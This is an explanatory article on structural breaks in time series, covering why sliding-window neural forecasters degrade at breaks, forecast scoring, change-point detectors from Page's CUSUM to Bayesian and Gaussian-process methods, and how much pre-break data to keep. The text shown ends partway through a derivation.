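# Structural breaks in time series: why sliding-window neural forecasters degrade and how they can be corrected

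## Time series, breaks and the windows forecasters learn from

A time series is a sequence of measurements of one quantity in time order, such as a city's hourly electricity demand, a shop's monthly sales or a patient's pulse. Forecasting a series means estimating its future values from its past ones, and every method relies on the future resembling the past in some respect. A structural break, or change point, is a moment after which a different process generates the series. A break can follow a new government policy, a change in a firm's prices or the servicing of a machine, and it makes earlier values a poor guide to later ones. Statisticians have tried to detect breaks since the 1950s, when the aim was to catch a shift in the average of a factory's output, according to *Selective review of offline change point detection methods* (Truong, Oudre and Vayatis, 2018). Breaks pose a further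 problem for neural networks, which are models with many adjustable parameters that learn from examples. Modellers train these networks on thousands of short windows cut from a long history, and if that history contains a break, the windows don't all come from the same process.

A shredding machine at a recycling company provides a good example of structural breaks. Its hydraulic oil runs through a filter, and a pollution reading, in millibar, rises as the filter clogs. When a technician replaces the filter, the reading drops and then starts rising again. *The DeepCAR Method* (Jungbluth and Lederer, 2023) uses 10,200 hourly readings from this machine and lists nine replacements, at hours 700, 1,970, 2,350, 2,730, 3,500, 4,320, 5,050, 6,250 and 7,100. The gaps between them range from 380 to 1,270 hours, or roughly 16 to 53 days, because machine use and filter wear vary, so the date alone does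 not predict the next drop.

### Stationary series and structural breaks

Stationary series are generally the easiest to forecast. *ARIMA models*, a chapter of OTexts' online forecasting textbook, defines a stationary series as one whose statistical properties do not depend on when it is observed. Strict stationarity means that, for every length s, the joint distribution of the values y_t, …, y_{t+s} is the same at every time t. Weak stationarity requires only that the mean and the autocovariances (how strongly values a fixed number of steps apart vary together) stay constant. Random noise around a fixed level is stationary, but a series with a trend or a yearly season is not. Values in a stationary series can still depend heavily on their neighbours, and forecasting models use that dependence.

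Truong and colleagues describe a series with breaks as piecewise stationary. Its characteristics hold steady, change abruptly at some unknown instants t_1 < t_2 < … < t_K, and hold steady again in between:

$$y_t \sim P_k \quad \text{for } t_k < t \le t_{k+1}$$

P_k is the whole process that generates the series during stretch k, including how each value depends on earlier ones. A stretch between two breaks is called a regime.

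A break can change any feature of the process. A shift in the mean is the most common case, such as the drop after a filter replacement. The variance changes when a sensor becomes noisier around the same average. The trend changes when operators start feeding the shredder dirtier scrap and the reading climbs faster. The periodicity of a factory's power use changes when it moves from two shifts a day to three. A change in dependence is the hardest to see. Suppose each value equals φ times the previous value plus noise, and φ switches from 0.8 to −0.8. The mean stays at zero and the variance is unchanged, so a histogram doesn't reveal the switch. But the series now zigzags instead of swinging slowly, and a forecaster that still uses the old φ gets the sign of the next value wrong at most steps.

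The filter series is not quite piecewise stationary, because the reading climbs within each regime. Taking differences between successive readings fixes this, since the differences hover around a small positive number, with one large negative value at each replacement. For a forecaster that reads a few days of data and predicts the next few, a replacement is an abrupt change of level from outside, and Jungbluth and Lederer treat it as a change in the process that generates the data. Over a century, irregular filter changes might instead look like part of a stationary series with no breaks. The OTexts chapter classes the boom and bust of Canadian lynx populations as stationary because the timing of the cycles is unpredictable in the long run. That view does not help a forecaster working a few days at a time.

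### Outliers, drift, recurring regimes and resets

An outlier is a value, or a short run of values, that departs from the pattern before the series returns to it. If the pollution sensor glitches for an hour, the process behind the readings has not changed, so the analyst can usually delete the affected readings. Deleting the data after a break would remove the information about how the process behaves now. An outlier and a break can look identical on the day they occur, since one low reading could come from a glitch or a new filter, and only later readings show which it was.

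Machine-learning researchers call a change in the process that generates the data concept drift, and *Handling Concept Drift in Global Time Series Forecasting* (2023) sorts it into four types. Sudden drift is a structural break. In incremental drift, the process passes through intermediate states on its way to a new one, as when a pump wears out over a year. In gradual drift, the series alternates between old and new behaviour until the new takes over. Recurring drift repeats, and in forecasting it has no sharp boundary with seasonality. Incremental and gradual drift have no single date, so it is unclear which data an instruction such as "discard everything before the break" would remove.

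Some regimes recur. An office building has a weekday pattern and a holiday pattern, and last year's holidays are a better guide to this year's than last week is. A maintenance reset also returns a drifting measurement to an earlier level, so readings after a filter change resemble those after the previous one, and the maintenance log often records the date. Old data therefore remain useful after a reset, but not after a permanent change such as a new type of pump.

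### How a series becomes training windows

To train a neural forecaster, a modeller slides a fixed-length frame along the historical series. The first L values in the frame are the input window, and the model learns to predict the next H values, the forecast horizon. *Channel Dependence, Limited Lookback Windows, and the Simplicity of Datasets* (Abdelmalak, Madhusudhanan and colleagues, 2025) sets out the usual formulation. Each position of the frame gives a pair (X, Y). The formulation treats these pairs as independent draws from one distribution p, and training searches for the model that minimises the expected error under p.

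Neighbouring windows share nearly all their values, so they are not independent, but this is a modest problem. A break violates the assumption that all windows come from the same distribution.

Consider twelve readings from a filter whose technician replaces it between the seventh and the eighth:

20, 22, 24, 26, 28, 30, 32 | 20, 22, 24, 26, 28

With an input window of three readings and a horizon of two, the frame has eight positions.

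| Window | Input | Horizon | Where the break falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20, 22, 24 | 26, 28 | outside |
| 2 | 22, 24, 26 | 28, 30 | outside |
| 3 | 24, 26, 28 | 30, 32 | outside |
| 4 | 26, 28, 30 | 32, 20 | inside the horizon |
| 5 | 28, 30, 32 | 20, 22 | between input and horizon |
| 6 | 30, 32, 20 | 22, 24 | inside the input |
| 7 | 32, 20, 22 | 24, 26 | inside the input |
| 8 | 20, 22, 24 | 26, 28 | outside |

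Windows 4 to 7 are straddling windows, which contain readings from both sides of the break. Window 8 repeats window 1 exactly, because a reset restores an earlier level.

Six of the eight inputs (windows 1 to 5 and window 8) climb by 2 at each step. The next reading rises by 2 again in five of them and falls by 12 in window 5. Suppose a very simple model must predict the same change after every steady climb. Minimising squared error gives the average of the six changes, a fall of one third, which never happens in the data. Minimising absolute error gives the median, a rise of 2, which is right for any hour without a replacement. A flexible network can also fail by learning that a drop follows a reading of 32. In the real series the replacement level varies, and Jungbluth and Lederer warn that training on such windows can lead a model to forecast drops that do not come.

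A single break, well away from any other and from the ends of the series, lies inside L + H − 1 windows. In the toy series, that is four of the eight windows. With the shredder's nine replacements, 2.6% of windows would straddle a break if each window covered 30 hours in total. The share rises to 17% with an input of 96 hours and a horizon of 96, and to 39% with an input of 336 hours and the same horizon. Abdelmalak and colleagues note that researchers often fix the input at 96 steps out of habit. When the team tuned the length, models that handle each variable separately did best with 96 only 11% of the time and mostly did best with 336 or 720. Those results come from benchmark datasets, but they suggest that the longer inputs that improve accuracy elsewhere are the most affected by frequent breaks.

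Windows that don't contain the break can also mislead a model if it pools windows from different regimes. *Adaptive Window Selection for Financial Risk Forecasting* (2026) gives an example with 500 observations, the first 250 from a distribution with mean μ₁ and the rest from one with mean μ₂. The average of all 500 is close to the midpoint of the two means, so its squared distance from the current mean, μ₂, is about (μ₁ − μ₂)²/4, and adding more data from the old regime would make the estimate worse.

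### Forecasts and how to score them

Many neural forecasters are recurrent networks, which read a series one step at a time and carry a summary of what they have read, the hidden state, from each step to the next. In symbols,

$$h_t = h(h_{t-1},\, z_{t-1},\, x_t,\, \Theta)$$

where z_{t−1} is the previous value, x_t holds side information such as the hour of the day, and Θ is the set of parameters that training adjusts. After a break the hidden state still carries traces of the old regime, and how fast they fade depends on Θ.

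A point forecast gives one number for each future step. A probabilistic forecast gives a distribution or a set of quantiles, which can show, for example, a 90% probability that tomorrow's noon reading will lie between 30 and 38. DeepAR, a prominent recurrent model, uses its hidden state to compute the mean and standard deviation of a normal distribution.

The root mean squared error (RMSE) scores point forecasts. It is the square root of the average squared difference between forecast and outcome, in the units of the data, and large misses dominate it. Because of the units, an RMSE in millibar cannot be set beside one in euros. Hyndman and Koehler (2006), in *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy*, introduced the mean absolute scaled error (MASE) to solve this. It divides the average absolute error over the horizon by the average error that a naive forecast makes on the training data:

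$$\text{MASE} = \frac{1}{H\,q}\sum_{k=1}^{H}|e_k|, \qquad q = \frac{1}{T-m}\sum_{i=1}^{T-m}|y_{i+m}-y_i|$$

Here e_k is the error of the forecast k steps ahead, q is the average error of the naive forecast, T is the length of the training data and m is the length of the season. For monthly data with a yearly pattern, m is 12. If there is no season, m is 1 and the naive forecast repeats the last value. A MASE below 1 means the forecast's error is smaller on average than the naive forecast's error in training.

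Large breaks in the training data make a MASE look better than it should, because they inflate the naive error that MASE divides by. Without the replacement, the naive error in the toy series would be 2 at every step. With it, ten of the eleven errors are 2 and one is 12, which raises the average by 45% to 2.9. A forecaster that misses by 2 then scores 0.69 instead of 1.00 with no gain in skill.

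Distributions need a different kind of score, one that takes the whole forecast distribution and the outcome and returns a number. A score is proper if forecasters get their best expected result by stating the distribution they believe. The log score is minus the logarithm of the density that the forecast gave to the outcome. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) extends absolute error to distributions, and equals it when the forecast puts all its weight on one value. A break can raise the log score far more than the CRPS. Suppose that after the reading of 32 a model forecasts a bell curve with mean 34 and standard deviation 1, and the replacement brings the reading down to 20. The CRPS is 13.4, close to the plain error of 14, while the log score is 98.9, against 0.9 for an outcome of exactly 34. Neural probabilistic forecasters commonly train by minimising the log score summed over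 batches of windows, as *Intermittent time series forecasting* (2026) describes, so a few windows that straddle a break can strongly affect what they learn.

Coverage is the share of outcomes that fall inside the stated intervals. Good 90% intervals should contain about 90% of outcomes, but very wide intervals would contain more, so coverage means little without width. Average coverage can also hide a break. If 100 of 1,000 hourly outcomes fall outside their 90% intervals, and all 100 come just after filter changes, overall coverage is exactly 90% but very low when the operator most needs a warning.

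### Three positions of a break

Suppose a forecaster at time T uses the last L values to predict the next H, and let c be the time of the first reading in the new regime. The break lies in the forecast horizon if T < c ≤ T + H, in the input window if T − L + 1 < c ≤ T, and in the training history if c ≤ T − L + 1. Every unanticipated break passes through all three positions as T advances. In the toy series, with L = 3 and H = 2, the replacement at c = 8 is in the horizon at T = 6 and T = 7, in the input window at T = 8 and T = 9, and in the training history from T = 10.

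In *SynForecast*, Sprangers, Challu and colleagues (2026) measured how the position of a break affects forecast error. They simulated panels of 300 monthly series, each 144 values long, and made copies that match the originals up to a chosen month and then shift permanently by three times the series' median standard deviation. Three methods forecast the last 18 months of both versions. Seasonal Naive repeats the value from the same month a year before. AutoETS fits exponential smoothing, which gives recent values more weight, to the entire history. NHITS is a neural network that reads the last 18 values. The table gives the rise in MASE that the shift caused. Both versions are scored on the scale of the original series, so the shift doesn't inflate the denominator.

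| Position of the shift | Seasonal Naive | AutoETS | NHITS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 72 months before the forecast | 0.000 | 0.070 | 0.005 |
| 36 months before | 0.000 | 0.070 | 0.014 |
| 18 months before | 0.000 | 0.078 | 0.334 |
| 6 months before | 1.140 | 0.150 | 1.393 |
| 1 month before | 1.620 | 1.441 | 1.903 |
| 6 months into the horizon | 1.140 | 1.280 | 1.333 |
| MASE with no shift | 1.012 | 0.807 | 0.716 |

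An old break in the training history barely hurt the network's forecasts here. But each simulated series had only one shift, and the input window was short, so few training windows straddled the break; the shredder has nine resets. The figure for 18 months before varied widely between repetitions and deserves little weight. Forecasters have the most freedom when a break is old, because the evidence is complete and there is time to study it. They can drop the straddling windows, drop or down-weight everything before the break, or add an input that marks the regime. They can also remove the step from the data, as the forecasting system in Google's BigQuery database does by detecting level shifts and adjusting the series before fitting (*ARIMA_PLUS*, 2025). The right choice depends on whether the old regime will return.

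The network did worst when its input window contained a break. Six months after the shift, its error had roughly tripled from 0.716, while AutoETS had nearly recovered. In principle, the forecaster could correct for this by ignoring the readings from before the break or rescaling them to the new level. Both require knowing that a break has happened, and one month after the shift there is only one reading to judge by. All three methods did badly at that point. With a maintenance log, the forecaster would know that the low reading came from a new filter and not a faulty sensor.

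If a break falls within the forecast horizon and there is no advance sign of it, no method can predict its timing from past values alone. A probabilistic forecaster can still account for the risk by learning how often breaks occur and how large they tend to be, and assigning some probability to a drop. This makes its intervals wider in all the weeks when no drop comes. If the date is already set, for example because the shredder's operators have booked a filter change for Thursday, the forecaster can take the booking as an input and predict the drop itself, provided that its training data include earlier replacements with their dates.

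## Detecting change points, from 1954

Correcting for a break usually starts with its date, which has to be estimated from the data if no log records it. An offline detector has the whole history, with many readings on both sides of each candidate date, so it suits cleaning a training set. An online detector receives readings one at a time and must act on the few that have arrived since the change. A forecaster needs an online detector when a break has just entered its input window. The number of readings between a break and the alarm is the detection delay, and an analyst can shorten it only by accepting more false alarms.

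### Page's cumulative sum

E. S. Page, a statistician at Cambridge, published the cumulative sum chart (CUSUM) in 1954 for factory inspection. Inspectors already used Shewhart charts, which raise an alarm when one measurement lies more than three standard deviations from its target. A small but lasting shift rarely produces such a measurement. Page's chart adds up the evidence from successive readings instead. With z_t as the reading's distance from its usual mean, in standard deviations, the chart keeps one sum for upward shifts and one for downward shifts:

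$$C_t^+ = \max(0,\; C_{t-1}^+ + z_t - k), \qquad C_t^- = \max(0,\; C_{t-1}^- - z_t - k)$$

The chart raises an alarm when either sum exceeds a threshold h. The allowance k pulls both sums back towards zero while nothing has changed. Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, recommends setting k to half the shift the analyst wants to detect. The paper cites a 1986 proof by Moustakides that this gives the shortest average delay in detecting that shift among all charts with the same false-alarm rate. The standard results assume a known mean, a known standard deviation and independent, normally distributed readings.

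With an allowance of 0.5 and a threshold of 5, a shift of 2 standard deviations adds an average of 1.5 to the upward sum at each reading, so the sum passes 5 at about the fourth reading. The textbook chapter *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* gives an average delay of 4.01 readings, and a false alarm every 465 readings when nothing has shifted. A Shewhart chart takes 6.30 readings to detect the same shift. For a shift of 1 standard deviation, the upward sum takes 10.4 readings and the Shewhart chart 43.9, but the Shewhart chart is faster for shifts of 3 standard deviations or more.

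A higher threshold means fewer false alarms and longer delays. Bourazas gives an approximation by Siegmund for the average number of readings until an alarm, where δ is the size of the shift (zero for false alarms):

$$N \approx \frac{e^{2\kappa b} - 2\kappa b - 1}{2\kappa^2}, \qquad \kappa = k - \delta, \quad b = h + 1.166$$

For false alarms, the two sums together give half this number. With an allowance of 0.5, the formula gives:

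| Threshold h | Readings between false alarms | Delay, shift of 0.5 | Delay, shift of 1 | Delay, shift of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 169 | 26.7 | 8.3 | 3.2 |
| 5 | 469 | 38.0 | 10.3 | 3.9 |
| 8 | 9,556 | 84.0 | 16.3 | 5.9 |

Raising the threshold from 5 to 8 makes false alarms about twenty times rarer. Detection then takes only two more readings if the shift is 2, but 46 more if the shift is 0.5. Over the 10,200 hours of the shredder record, noise alone would trigger about 22 alarms at a threshold of 5 and about one at a threshold of 8. The record contains nine real filter changes. Each is a large drop, so the higher threshold is clearly the better choice here.

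CUSUM is better at detecting a break than at dating it. Bourazas's rule puts the break just after the sum was last at zero. In the textbook chapter's worked example, the mean rises by about 1.3 standard deviations after the seventh reading, and the chart signals at the twelfth. But the upward sum was last at zero at the first reading, because chance had kept it slightly positive before the shift. The rule therefore dates the break to the second reading, six readings too early. That error hardly matters for an alarm, but it matters when deciding where to cut a training history.

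### Tests for one break, at a known or unknown date

Economists approached the problem from the other direction, with the complete record in hand. Gregory Chow's test of 1960 asks whether one regression fits the whole series as well as two separate regressions, one on each side of a given date τ. If S is the sum of squared errors from the single regression and S(τ) the total from the two, the statistic is

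$$F(\tau) = \frac{(S - S(\tau))/q}{S(\tau)/(n - m)}$$

where q is the number of coefficients that may change, m the number of coefficients in the split model and n the number of observations. A large F means that splitting the data removes more error than chance would. The test assumes that the error variance is the same on both sides, and that the analyst chose the date without looking at the data. A date from a maintenance log meets the second condition.

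For cases where no log records the break date, Quandt proposed in 1960 calculating F at every plausible date and keeping the largest value. The largest of many F values is often big by luck alone, so using the ordinary tables produces far too many false breaks. Andrews (1993) worked out the correct distribution in *Tests for Parameter Instability and Structural Change with Unknown Change Point*. It is nonstandard because a break date has no meaning if there was no break.

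Andrews's cut-offs are much higher than the usual chi-square ones. Hansen (2012), in *Structural Breaks*, tested a model of quarterly US economic growth from 1960 to 2011 for a change in seven coefficients and got a largest statistic of 27. This is well above the chi-square 1% cut-off of 18.5 but only just above Andrews's cut-off of 26.72. When Hansen instead compared the statistic with those from simulated series with no break, the p-value rose from 0.008 to 0.106. He concluded that the test finds far too many breaks in small samples. O'Reilly and Whelan (2005), in *Testing Parameter Stability*, found that Andrews's cut-offs also work poorly when the predictors are highly persistent or the error variance changes. Persistent predictors are common in forecasting, where the predictors are often the series' own recent values.

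The textbook chapter *Nonstationarity II* notes that the test also rejects when the relationship drifts slowly, so a rejection does not prove that the change was sudden. With slow drift, the date with the largest F does not mark any event.

For forecasting, the test's worst limitation is that it leaves out the end of the record. The search usually covers only the middle 70% of dates, because a regression on a handful of points is unreliable. An analyst who ran the test on the shredder at hour 7,200 would exclude everything after hour 6,120, including the replacements at hours 6,250 and 7,100. Hansen calls the end of the record a critical period for forecasting and describes a later test by Andrews for breaks there. That test compares the errors in the last few observations with the errors in every earlier stretch of the same length.

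### Several breaks at once

A long history usually has more than one break. Bai and Perron (1995), in *Estimating and Testing Linear Models with Multiple Structural Changes*, a working paper that became a standard reference after its publication in 1998, estimated all the dates together. In their model some coefficients stay fixed and others change at each break:

$$y_t = x_t'\beta + z_t'\delta_j + u_t \quad \text{for } T_{j-1} < t \le T_j$$

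Here β applies throughout, δ_j applies only in regime j, and u_t is the error. The estimated dates T_1, …, T_m minimize the total squared error. Trying every combination of dates is infeasible, since there are about 3 × 10³⁰ ways to place nine breaks in 10,200 readings. But all of these combinations are made from the same set of about 52 million possible segments. Dynamic programming, which builds the best division of a long stretch from the best divisions of shorter ones, therefore finds the exact optimum. Bai and Perron (2003) showed in *Computation and analysis of multiple structural change models* that the number of least-squares operations grows with the square of the series length, however many breaks there are.

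To choose the number of breaks, the method tests whether adding one more would significantly improve the fit, and repeats the test until it would not. The theory requires each regime to make up a fixed share of the sample as the sample grows. If the predictors whose coefficients change include past values of the series, the theory also requires that the errors not be autocorrelated.

Even then, the dates are estimates. Bai and Perron proved that the error in a date, as a share of the sample, shrinks in proportion to 1/T, where T is the number of observations. The error measured in observations therefore stays about the same size however long the record gets. In his growth model, Hansen estimated a break at the end of 1980. One method gave a 90% interval from 1979 to 1982, and a second, designed for small and moderate breaks, gave 1981 to 2011, which excludes the estimate. Hansen was surer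 that the variance of growth had changed, falling from 14.8 to 4.9 in 1983, but the second method's interval for that date ran from 1980 to 1993. Anyone who discards the windows that straddle an estimated break date should probably discard some extra ones around it.

### Bayesian online detection

A Bayesian detector puts probabilities on the possible dates and doesn't have to pick one. Adams and MacKay (2007), in *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection*, track the run length r_t, the number of readings since the last break. For each possible run length r, the data since that break give a predictive distribution, and π_t^{(r)} is the density it assigned to the newest reading. Two updates follow:

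$$P(r_t = r+1,\, x_{1:t}) = P(r_{t-1} = r,\, x_{1:t-1})\; \pi_t^{(r)}\; (1 - H)$$

$$P(r_t = 0,\, x_{1:t}) = \sum_r P(r_{t-1} = r,\, x_{1:t-1})\; \pi_t^{(r)}\; H$$

In the first case, the regime continues and the run grows by one, while in the second, a break resets the run to zero. The hazard, H, is the prior probability of a break at each step. If breaks occur every λ readings on average, and the chance of a break doesn't depend on how long the regime has lasted, H is 1/λ. Dividing each result by the total over all run lengths gives the run-length posterior.

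Suppose a long regime has settled at a mean of 0 with noise of standard deviation 1, and breaks come every 250 readings on average. A new regime's mean is drawn from a bell curve around 0 with standard deviation 5. Then three readings of 3 arrive in a row. The probability that a break has happened is 6% after the first, 79% after the second and above 99% after the third. If the second reading had been 0 instead, the probability would have dropped below 1%, and the detector would have treated the first as an outlier, like the glitch in the previous section, rather than as a break, like the new filter.

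The forecast is an average of the predictions for each run length, weighted by the run lengths' posterior probabilities, so a doubtful break shifts the forecast only part of the way. Some recent transformers also average over possible break dates. Adams and MacKay tried the method on 4,050 magnetic measurements from a well, daily returns of the Dow Jones index from 1972 to 1975, and British coal-mining disasters from 1851 to 1962. In the well data, the run length dropped to zero at the abrupt changes in the mean, and the predictive variance rose immediately afterwards, as it should when the forecaster has little data about the new regime. These are demonstrations, and the paper does not count missed breaks or false alarms.

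The method assumes that readings within a regime are independent draws from one distribution, and that each regime's parameters are unrelated to those of earlier regimes. The shredder violates both assumptions because its readings climb and then reset. A constant hazard is also wrong for a filter, which is more likely to need changing as it ages, but the general method allows the hazard to rise with the run length.

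### Penalised segmentation and moving sums

Offline detectors of the 2010s had to handle much longer series. One approach gives each segment a cost, such as its squared error around its own mean, and charges a penalty ξ per segment so that extra breaks have to pay for themselves. The lowest total cost for the first v readings follows from the costs of shorter stretches:

$$Q(v) = \min_{u < v}\; \big[\, Q(u) + C(x_{u+1:v}) + \xi \,\big]$$

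Here u is the position of the last break. Searching every u for every v takes a number of steps proportional to n². Killick and colleagues avoided most of this search in *Optimal detection of changepoints with a linear computational cost* (2011), which appeared in a journal in 2012. Their algorithm, PELT (pruned exact linear time), permanently drops a candidate u as soon as

$$Q(u) + C(x_{u+1:v}) + K \ge Q(v)$$

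where K is a constant such that splitting a segment always lowers its cost by at least K. For squared error, K can be zero. If the condition holds, a last break at v will be at least as good as a last break at u for every later stretch, so dropping u cannot change the answer. *On Optimal Multiple Changepoint Algorithms for Large Data* (2014) notes that the running time becomes linear mainly when the number of breaks grows in proportion to the length of the series. With few breaks, it can still grow with the square of the length. *A computationally efficient nonparametric approach for changepoint detection* (2016) uses the same pruning with a cost that does not require a particular distribution.

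The penalty serves the same purpose as CUSUM's threshold. Splitting a stretch into pieces of n₁ and n₂ readings whose means differ by δ lowers the squared error by about δ²n₁n₂/(n₁ + n₂). With 50 readings on each side and a shift of 1 noise standard deviation, the reduction is 25 times the noise variance. A common penalty is 2 ln n times the noise variance, where n is the length of the record. For the shredder record that is 18.5 times the variance, so the algorithm would usually add the break. With 25 readings on each side, the reduction is 12.5 times the variance, and the algorithm would usually miss the same shift.

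Moving sums (MOSUM) make the same comparison locally. At each time t, the statistic compares the sum of the next G readings with the sum of the last G:

$$M_t = \frac{1}{\sigma\sqrt{2G}} \left|\, \sum_{i=t+1}^{t+G} x_i - \sum_{i=t-G+1}^{t} x_i \,\right|$$

G is the bandwidth and σ the noise standard deviation. If the noise is independent and there is no break, the scaled difference inside the bars has a standard deviation of 1. At a break of δ standard deviations, its expected size is δ√(G/2). A bandwidth of 50 and a shift of 1 standard deviation therefore give a peak of 5. Its square, 25, equals the saving in squared error above. The analyst marks a break at each local peak above a threshold, as Jungbluth and Lederer do to clean the training history of their DeepCAR model.

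With independent normal noise and a threshold of 4.5, the chance of any false detection in 10,200 readings is a few per cent. But the value at the true date varies around 5 with a standard deviation of 1, so it exceeds 4.5 only about seven times in ten. A threshold of 3.5 would catch 93% of such breaks but produce roughly one false detection per series. A wider bandwidth helps with both missed breaks and false detections, since a bandwidth of 100 raises the expected peak to 7.1. The spacing of the breaks limits the bandwidth, because the G readings on each side must not contain another break. The shortest gap between the shredder's replacements is 380 hours, so a bandwidth of 100 is well within the limit.

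With the same bandwidth, MOSUM would be a slow online detector. After a shift of 1, each new reading raises the expected value of the latest statistic by only 0.1, so it takes 45 readings to reach 4.5. A CUSUM with an equally low false-alarm rate needs roughly half as many, because it assumes that the old mean is known, whereas MOSUM estimates it from 50 noisy readings.

### Why trend, season and autocorrelation cause false detections

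All of these calculations assume that readings scatter independently around a fixed level between breaks, which few real series do. Suppose a filter reading rises by 0.02 noise standard deviations an hour. After 25 hours the expected reading is above CUSUM's allowance of 0.5, and about 22 hours later the sum passes 5, even though there has been no break. For MOSUM with a bandwidth of 50, the two windows are centred 50 hours apart, so their averages differ by 50 × 0.02 = 1 standard deviation. The expected statistic is 5 throughout the climb, the same as the peak for a real shift of 1 standard deviation.

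Seasonality has a similar effect. If demand swings each day by 2 standard deviations above and below its mean, CUSUM's upward sum reaches about 10 by the end of every high period, and its downward sum does the same at night. MOSUM avoids this with a bandwidth of 48 hours, because both of its sums then contain two whole days and the cycle cancels. A bandwidth of 12 hours would compare days with nights and produce peaks twice a day.

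Autocorrelation is harder to spot on a plot. When each value stays close to the one before, a series wanders away from its mean for long stretches, and each stretch looks like a small shift. Bourazas considers an upward CUSUM set to give one false alarm every 200 independent readings. If each reading's deviation from the mean is 0.5 times the previous one plus noise, false alarms come every 38 readings. If the factor is −0.5 instead of 0.5, they come every 743, and real shifts take longer to detect. The effect on MOSUM grows quickly with persistence. At a factor of 0.8, the noise in the sums is about three times what the formula assumes, so a threshold of 4.5 works like a threshold of 1.5.

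The standard way to avoid false alarms caused by autocorrelation is to fit a forecasting model to a stable stretch of data and run the detector on its residuals, the differences between forecast and outcome, which are roughly independent if the model is right. But the model can also hide most of a break. Suppose the autoregressive factor is 0.8 and the mean jumps by δ. The first residual after the jump shifts by the full δ. From the second reading on, the forecast partly reflects the new level because it uses the previous value, so each residual shifts by only δ × (1 − 0.8), a fifth of the jump.

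### Neural and Gaussian-process detectors, 2025 and 2026

A CUSUM on the mean has no shift to find in a change of dependence, such as the previous section's switch in φ from 0.8 to −0.8. Geng and Michailidis (2025), in *Neural Network-Based Change Point Detection for Large-Scale Time-Evolving Data*, look for such changes with a neural network. At each candidate time t they train a feed-forward network, which maps inputs to outputs without any memory, on the window just before t, and measure its squared error on the window just after:

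$$E(t) = \sum_{i=t}^{t+T_2} \lVert Y_i - \hat f(X_i) \rVert^2$$

Y_i is the value to predict, X_i holds the predictors, which may be past values of the series, and f̂ is the trained network. The error is mostly noise if the process has not changed, but it peaks if a break falls at t, because the network was trained on the old process and is tested only on the new one. The algorithm slides a third window along E(t). Wherever the highest and lowest values in that window differ by more than a threshold, it reports a break at the highest point. Detectors that trigger retraining monitor a forecaster's own errors in much the same way.

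Geng and Michailidis prove that the estimated date lies within a bounded distance of the true one, with a probability that rises with the window length. For a single output series, the proof requires the expected squared change in the predictions to exceed four times the noise variance. A plain shift in the mean must therefore exceed 2 standard deviations, so the guarantee does not cover the shift of 1 in the MOSUM example. It does cover the switch in φ, where the expected squared change is about 7 times the noise variance. They suggest windows of about √n readings for independent data, which is 101 for the shredder, and longer windows for dependent data. The method needs four days of readings after a break, so it is useful for cleaning historical data but too slow for raising an alarm.

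Isupova, Kuzin and colleagues (2026), in *Time Series Change Point Detection with Gaussian Processes*, designed a detector for online use. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over whole curves, in which a covariance function determines how strongly the values at two times vary together. It can therefore include autocorrelation directly, and a periodic covariance function can include a season. A break is a change in the process's parameters. The test takes the last L readings y and calculates

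$$T = (y - \mu_0)^\top (K_0 + \sigma_0^2 I)^{-1} (y - \mu_0)$$

where μ₀, K₀ and σ₀² are the mean, covariance matrix and noise variance before any break, and I is the identity matrix. Without a break, T follows a chi-square distribution with L degrees of freedom, and an unusually high or low value raises an alarm. The analyst needs no model of what comes after the break, and L can be as small as 3 to 10.

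The test detects increases in wiggliness or variance far better than decreases. In simulations with L = 10, its theoretical chance of rejecting "no change" was 0.99 when the curve became three times as wiggly and 0.95 when its variance quadrupled. The chance was only 0.06 when the curve became much smoother and 0.10 when the variance fell to 0.3 of its old value, because smoother or less variable data still look plausible under a model that allows for more variation. Missing those breaks would harm forecasts less, though the forecast intervals would stay too wide.

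Isupova and colleagues compared their detectors with a Bayesian online detector built on Gaussian processes. They recommend the version of their detector that re-estimates its parameters only after each alarm, mainly for its speed. When the variance fell, that version missed 17% of breaks and the Bayesian detector missed 50%. But the recommended version gave more false alarms, and on the two easy changes it took 6.5 and 8.7 readings to react, while the Bayesian detector took 2.4 and 2.1.

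They also ran the methods on six recordings of dancing honey bees, which switch between turning left, turning right and waggling. The recommended version missed between 26% and 60% of the switches, and the Bayesian detector missed between 43% and all of them. Page's 1954 CUSUM, restarted after each alarm, missed at most 14%, but it also gave a false alarm every 11 to 14 steps, compared with every 17 to 24 for the recommended version. An alarm counted as correct if it came between 5 steps before a switch and 15 steps after it, so alarms as frequent as CUSUM's will land in most of those intervals by chance.

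## How much pre-break history to keep, from the 1990s

For decades after Chow's test, economists mostly studied whether and when a series had changed. In the 1990s they began studying what a forecaster should do after a change, especially how much of the older data to keep.

### Why shifts in level cause forecast failures

The econometricians Michael Clements and David Hendry argued in 1998 that structural change is the main source of forecast error. *Robust forecast methods and monitoring during structural change* (Eklund, Kapetanios and Price, 2013) reports that in 2000 Hendry traced most forecast failures to lasting shifts in the fixed parts of a model, such as its average level.

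Suppose a model predicts that each reading's deviation from the mean will be φ times the previous deviation. Its forecasts drift back towards the mean estimated in training. If the true mean has since moved by D, a forecast h steps ahead is off by (1 − φ^h)D on average. With φ = 0.8, the average error is 0.2D one step ahead and 0.89D ten steps ahead. These average errors all have the same sign and persist until the modeller re-estimates the mean.

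If φ changes but the mean doesn't, the forecast errors average out to zero but can still be large. In the earlier example, switching φ from 0.8 to −0.8 multiplies the one-step squared error by about eight. So the case for worrying most about level shifts depends partly on how often they occur in economic data.

In 1996 James Stock and Mark Watson found breaks in a wide range of US macroeconomic series, but modelling those breaks barely reduced the mean squared forecast error. The improvement was much smaller than we would expect if breaks caused most forecast failures. According to Pick (2017), in *Do structural breaks matter when forecasting?*, Stock and Watson concluded that statistically significant parameter changes "might be only marginally significant from a forecasting perspective".

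### Bias against variance

The two findings are compatible, because the damage from a break depends heavily on its size. *Selection of Estimation Window in the Presence of Breaks* (Pesaran and Timmermann, 2006 working paper, published in a journal in 2007) analysed the trade-off for linear regression. Pre-break data bias the estimates but reduce their variance, because a larger sample averages out more noise.

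The simplest case is a constant level plus independent noise of variance V, where the forecast is an average of past readings. Suppose the level shifted by D, with m readings before the break and n after it. The average of all n + m readings has a noise variance of V/(n + m). A share m/(n + m) of the readings comes from the old level, which pulls the average away from the current level by mD/(n + m). The expected squared error of the estimated level is the variance plus the squared bias:

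$$\frac{V}{n+m} + \left(\frac{mD}{n+m}\right)^2$$

Averaging only the post-break readings gives an error of V/n. Keeping everything is better if the squared bias is smaller than the saving in variance:

$$\frac{m^2D^2}{(n+m)^2} < \frac{V}{n} - \frac{V}{n+m} = \frac{mV}{n(n+m)}$$

Multiplying both sides by (n + m)²/(m²V) leaves

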